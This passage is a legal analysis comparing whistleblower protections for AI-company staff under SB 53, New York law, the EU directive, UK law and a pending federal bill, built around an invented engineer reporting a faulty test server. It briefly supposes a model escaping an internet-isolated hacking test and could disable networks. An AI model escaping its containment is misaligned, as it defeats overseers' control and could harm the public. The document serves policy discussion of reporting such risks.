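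The engineer's fear fits the last two, but she may not be able to show that the harm would be so great. An escaped model might disable a hospital network, or it might copy some files and hurt nobody. Suppose she thinks one escape in 50 would cause $1 billion of damage. With a 5 per cent chance of an escape, the chance of that damage is 0.1 per cent, and the expected loss is $1 million. An insurer would take that seriously, but SB 53 sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material.

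LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and fears that it will discourage people from reporting. It points out that a risk of 49 deaths appears to fall outside the law, as might hundreds of deaths spread over several incidents. The engineer only wants somebody to look at a server and shouldn't need to estimate a death toll first, even though a high threshold spares the state from investigating every disagreement about a chatbot.

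She may have a better argument if her company has made a specific promise. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If the company states in its framework that it tests hacking only in environments isolated from the internet, the faulty server may put it in breach of SB 53. Section 1102.5 would then protect any employee who reported this to the government, whether or not she was a covered employee.

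### Whom she can tell, and what she can win

SB 53 protects covered employees who tell their manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, the state Attorney General or a federal authority. The engineer's first two conversations could therefore qualify, but the third couldn't, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists newspapers. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators either. Anthropic encourages its employees to confide in the METR staff working there, but SB 53 doesn't clearly protect employees who do so if the company later changes its mind.

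Evaluators are poorly protected. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection against retaliation, and that California's whistleblower laws don't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire for red-teaming and safety tests. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would bear the risk that the court would disagree.

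Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, the company must update the person who made a report every month. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. OpenAI's own policy, by contrast, lets its Compliance team decide whether to tell directors about a reported catastrophic risk. Quarterly sharing can still be too slow if a launch is only weeks away.

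LawAI found that an employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for the belief. Someone who was honest but had weak evidence could use the channel correctly, be identified, lose her job and have no claim under SB 53.

If the company dismisses the engineer, SB 53 makes her case easier to prove than it would be in an ordinary lawsuit. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge who thought this 60 per cent likely would side with the company on this point under the usual civil standard, but would side with the engineer under SB 53, because clear and convincing evidence requires much more certainty.

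This rule could matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. Mikita Balesni says he had discussed with a senior executive his worries about models with unreadable reasoning. SB 53 might protect that conversation if he was a covered employee and was warning of a catastrophic risk. The law's list of recipients does not cover his exchanges with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked outside the company. OpenAI could argue that it would have dismissed him for those exchanges alone, but it would need strong evidence.

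A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the engineer wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers. This could help more than a fine would, because few people can afford to sue a rich company for years. The Labor Commissioner's penalty for violating the whistleblower rules is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Other violations of SB 53 can bring penalties of up to $1 million.

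None of this guarantees that anyone will repair the server. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. LawAI wants California to give its agencies access to specialists who can assess a technical warning. Without them, the state could protect the engineer from retaliation but not understand her warning.

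### Contracts that American law overrides

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that would prevent a protected disclosure. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't stop an engineer from making such a disclosure to her manager or the Attorney General, but this provision doesn't cover what she tells a newspaper.

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars employers from using non-disparagement clauses or exit agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. It covers any conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful, not just harassment. The protection applies to any audience, so the engineer could tell a journalist about a suspected violation without breaching such a clause. But it doesn't extend to disclosures about careless decisions that break no law, and companies may still protect trade secrets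 and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts.

The same act requires employers to tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer, and to give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline in 2024 would normally have included exactly five business days, so the exit papers that caused so much anger could have complied with this part of the law. This suggests that five days is too short for an agreement that could affect millions of dollars in equity.

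Federal securities law limits confidentiality agreements more strictly, but it protects only reports about securities violations. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible violation to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can enforce the rule without showing that an agreement silenced anyone, and it can act against privately held companies. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up the financial awards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers.

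In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI denied trying to stop staff from going to regulators. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements that summer. The complaint has led to no publicly known penalty, but SEC investigations are usually confidential, so this is only weak evidence that the agreements were lawful.

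The SEC's rule would help the engineer only if her warning was also relevant to investors. If her company had raised money by telling them that its tests were fully isolated, she could report the faulty server as evidence that the statement was misleading. If the company had told them nothing about testing, the faulty server would probably fall outside the SEC's authority.

Labour law gives employees some protection against restrictive severance agreements. In *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 case involving a Michigan hospital, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. A federal appeals court upheld the result without endorsing all of the board's reasoning. In February 2025, the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the ruling. The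 general counsel chooses which cases to bring, and the president appoints the board's members, so this protection can weaken without a change in the statute.

Even if the ruling were firm, it would leave out many people in AI safety. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors, so the head of a testing team couldn't rely on it. The Act also protects speech about working conditions more than speech about risks to the public. A complaint that testers have too few days to do their jobs might count as speech about both, but a complaint about the server might not.

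### The same warning in New York

An engineer in a New York office has a simpler case. Section 740 of the state's labour law, expanded in 2022, protects current and former employees and many independent contractors who report something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that a danger to a single person can be enough, so the engineer wouldn't need to show a risk of 50 casualties.

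New York protects warnings to both her manager and the regulator. She normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to the regulator, and she has done that. The law lets people go straight to the regulator in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence. A newspaper doesn't count as a public body, so New York wouldn't protect her third step either.

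If the company retaliates, a court can give the employee back her job and lost pay, make the company pay her legal fees, and award punitive damages if the company acted maliciously. She has two years to sue. Two colleagues who do the same work and report the same server could therefore have quite different rights if one works in Manhattan and the other in San Francisco.

### Europe and Britain allow some public warnings

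The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and volunteers, as well as colleagues and relatives who could suffer because of a report. Without the protection for relatives, a company that couldn't legally punish an employee might punish their spouse instead. LawAI considers this protection especially relevant to AI because both partners in a couple often work in the industry.

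The directive covers breaches of EU law, so it seems to have the same gap as most American laws. The AI Act narrows the gap by turning some dangers into breaches. Companies that provide the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company that ignored a known escape route might be failing to do so. If the engineer worked in Dublin, she could report the server on that basis.

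Her company would have a serious argument that the AI Act doesn't cover her concern, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and she is worried about a test. She could answer that the duty to manage systemic risks covers a model's whole life, including its development. Courts haven't settled who is right. But even if she is wrong, she keeps her protection as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that her report was true and fell within the directive.

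An employee could report directly to the EU's AI Office through an encrypted tool that opened in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. For the first eight months, the EU's whistleblower directive did not protect people who used the tool to report a breach of the AI Act alone, so anonymity was their main defence.

An engineer in San Francisco might also want to use the AI Office's tool, because the office has powers over models that California's Attorney General lacks. But the European directive gives her little protection against an employer in California, and SB 53 doesn't include any foreign authority in its list of who can receive a protected report. Section 1102.5 refers more generally to government agencies, and a court would have to decide whether that includes the AI Office.

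Unlike the American laws, the directive can protect the engineer for talking to the newspaper. She may go public if an authority hasn't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. In the invented case, she waited only three weeks after telling the regulator, so she would need one of the exceptions, such as reasonable grounds to believe the danger was imminent. A large test would help her argument if it were planned for the following Monday, but not if it were planned for next year.

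If an employer punishes an AI employee after she reports a breach, the employer has to prove that it had another justified reason. She can't sign away these rights, and a confidentiality agreement can't make her liable for disclosing what she reasonably thought was necessary to reveal the breach.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects reports of crimes and breaches of legal duties. It also protects disclosures of information tending to show that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", so the engineer doesn't need to find a broken law. She must, however, reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest.

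The word "likely" could still weaken her claim. In *Kraus v Penta* (2004), a British appeal tribunal read it as more probable than not, and the engineer thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance of an escape. Her lawyer could answer that exposing people to a serious risk endangers them, even if the harm itself is improbable. Someone who drives at twice the speed limit endangers pedestrians although he will probably hit nobody. That seems the better reading for risks of this kind, but it is not a settled rule.

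Telling her manager is the easiest step to protect. If she reports to an outside body, it must be one that the government has prescribed for the subject. Britain has no single AI regulator, so she might have to go to the data protection authority, if the server exposes personal data, or to a member of parliament, who also counts as a prescribed person. She can go to a newspaper if she has already told her employer, believes the information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain and behaves reasonably. Her report to her manager in the first week therefore strengthens her position if she goes to a newspaper in the sixth.

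Section 43J of the same act voids any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. As IBTimes UK explains, this applies to Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism. Andreas Kirsch was right that the clause he had signed contained no exception for such disclosures, but the act provides one.

Section 43J cancels only part of the clause. The law may protect a former DeepMind engineer who reveals that a model endangers people, but calling Google's military contracts shameful is an opinion and may not count as a protected disclosure. Google's promise not to enforce the clause against former employees covers both cases.

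In Britain, dismissing someone mainly because of a protected disclosure is unfair dismissal, and a tribunal can award uncapped compensation. Such a claim is harder to prove than in California, where the disclosure need only have contributed to the employer's decision.

### What the federal bill would add

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would give AI staff across the country similar rights. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

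The bill also protects reports of security weaknesses that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI technology. This might be the engineer's easiest route, because if outsiders could use the faulty server to copy the model's weights, she could report it as a security vulnerability without having to show how much harm would follow. LawAI considers the bill's protection for reporting dangers that break no law its most important feature, since California's general whistleblower law doesn't provide it.

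Courts have some experience with the standard because it comes from the law for government employees. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was and sided with her on that disclosure, and she later got her job back. By the same test, the engineer could argue that the danger is substantial because there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack within weeks, and clearly specific because it involves one particular server.

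However, Chambers had spoken to a newspaper, and the AI bill wouldn't protect that. The bill covers reports to a supervisor, to colleagues with authority to act, to regulators and law enforcement, and to any member of Congress, but not to journalists, nonprofit groups or outside evaluators.

Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had made no final decision after 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury trial. If she won, she could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would have lost $600,000 in pay, so if she won, the company would owe her $1.2 million plus interest. For many AI researchers, the court's treatment of unvested shares would matter more, but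 the bill doesn't mention them.

An employee must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, under the procedure of an aviation law that allows only 90 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for bringing a claim, but that period applies to the lawsuit, so an employee who relies on it could miss the earlier deadline.

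The bill also says that no contract can waive these rights. A company couldn't force the engineer into private arbitration, where disputes are usually confidential, before she sought help from the department or a court. Because the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, a former employee might also be able to challenge being excluded from a tender offer for reporting to a regulator. Courts would have to confirm that reading, but it would counter one of the most powerful threats in OpenAI's old agreements.

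### Objections and gaps

Employers can reasonably object that the bill is too broad. Its definition of AI includes machine learning in general, and it applies to almost any business that pays somebody to work. A bank that uses software to approve loans could face claims under it, though its supporters mostly talk about frontier models. Because the bill covers every breach of federal law related to the use of AI, an ordinary dispute about lending rules might become an AI case with double back pay. Congress could avoid much of this by applying the danger standard widely but limiting the bill's other provisions to companies that develop the most capable models.

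A company might also worry that employees could give trade secrets to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices can leak. This isn't a new kind of risk, because Sarbanes-Oxley already allows reports to any member. Requiring a secure channel for technical details would be reasonable, as long as employees who use the wrong channel keep their protection.

The bill's supporters also have criticisms. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and CARMA, a research centre on AI risk, proposes removing the words "failure to appropriately respond" because the bill doesn't define them. As the bill is written, the engineer may have to show both that the danger is real and that her company handled it badly. She knows about the server, but she may not know what the security team did after her manager passed on the message. The amendment would let her report the danger itself.

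AIWI also notes that the bill's protection extends no further than former employees and independent contractors. That could exclude an employee of an outside evaluation group who has no contract with the AI company, although she may know as much about a test as anyone inside the company. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers informants no financial reward.

The bill's enforcement section leaves another gap, because an employee can complain only after the company has retaliated against her. The SEC can fine a company under its own rule simply for putting an illegal gag clause in its contracts, but nobody could do that under the bill. If every employee stayed silent out of fear of such a clause, there would be no retaliation and so no case.

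### Why the bill has not passed

The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

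In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains that this procedure is fast but a single senator can stop it, and that senators from both parties blocked many bills that way in the last week before the election campaign. Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Another Republican, John Kennedy, had told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the weeks after them (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

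Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that that month's elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December, so the amendment could in principle still become law. If it doesn't, the bill expires with the old Congress in early January and a member will have to reintroduce it. Its support in both parties should make that easy, but it also had that support in 2025 and still hasn't passed.

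Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's existing protection. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and it would replace state safety laws for frontier models with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Under Trahan's summary of 19 November, more protective state laws would stand, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. If Congress removed SB 53's duties without that exception, AI employees in California could no longer report a breach of them. They could report breaches of the new federal duties instead, but how much that helped would depend on those duties. The engineer might lose her best argument if the federal rules didn't require her company to keep its promise about isolated tests.

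The table compares the main laws with the federal bill, which is not in force.

| Law | Who is covered | Which concerns | Which recipients | What remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53's safety duties | Managers, covered colleagues with authority to act, Attorney General, federal authorities | Court orders, damages, legal fees |
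| California: section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of law | Managers, colleagues with authority to act, government agencies | Damages and court orders; penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California: Silenced No More Act | Employees and people leaving a job | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone, including the press | The restrictive term can't be enforced |
| New York: section 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors and public bodies | Job back, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
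| SEC rule 21F-17 | Anyone with information | Possible securities violations | SEC | SEC can penalise the company for impeding reports |
| National Labor Relations Act | Employees, except supervisors | Working conditions | Colleagues, the labour board and, in some cases, the public | Labour board can order the company to withdraw unlawful terms and reinstate staff |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders and some relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer and authorities; the press under conditions | Employer must justify its action; remedies under national law |
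| UK: Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer and prescribed bodies; the press under conditions | Uncapped compensation; gag terms void for protected disclosures |
| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses | Managers, colleagues with authority to act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Job back, double lost pay, damages and legal costs |
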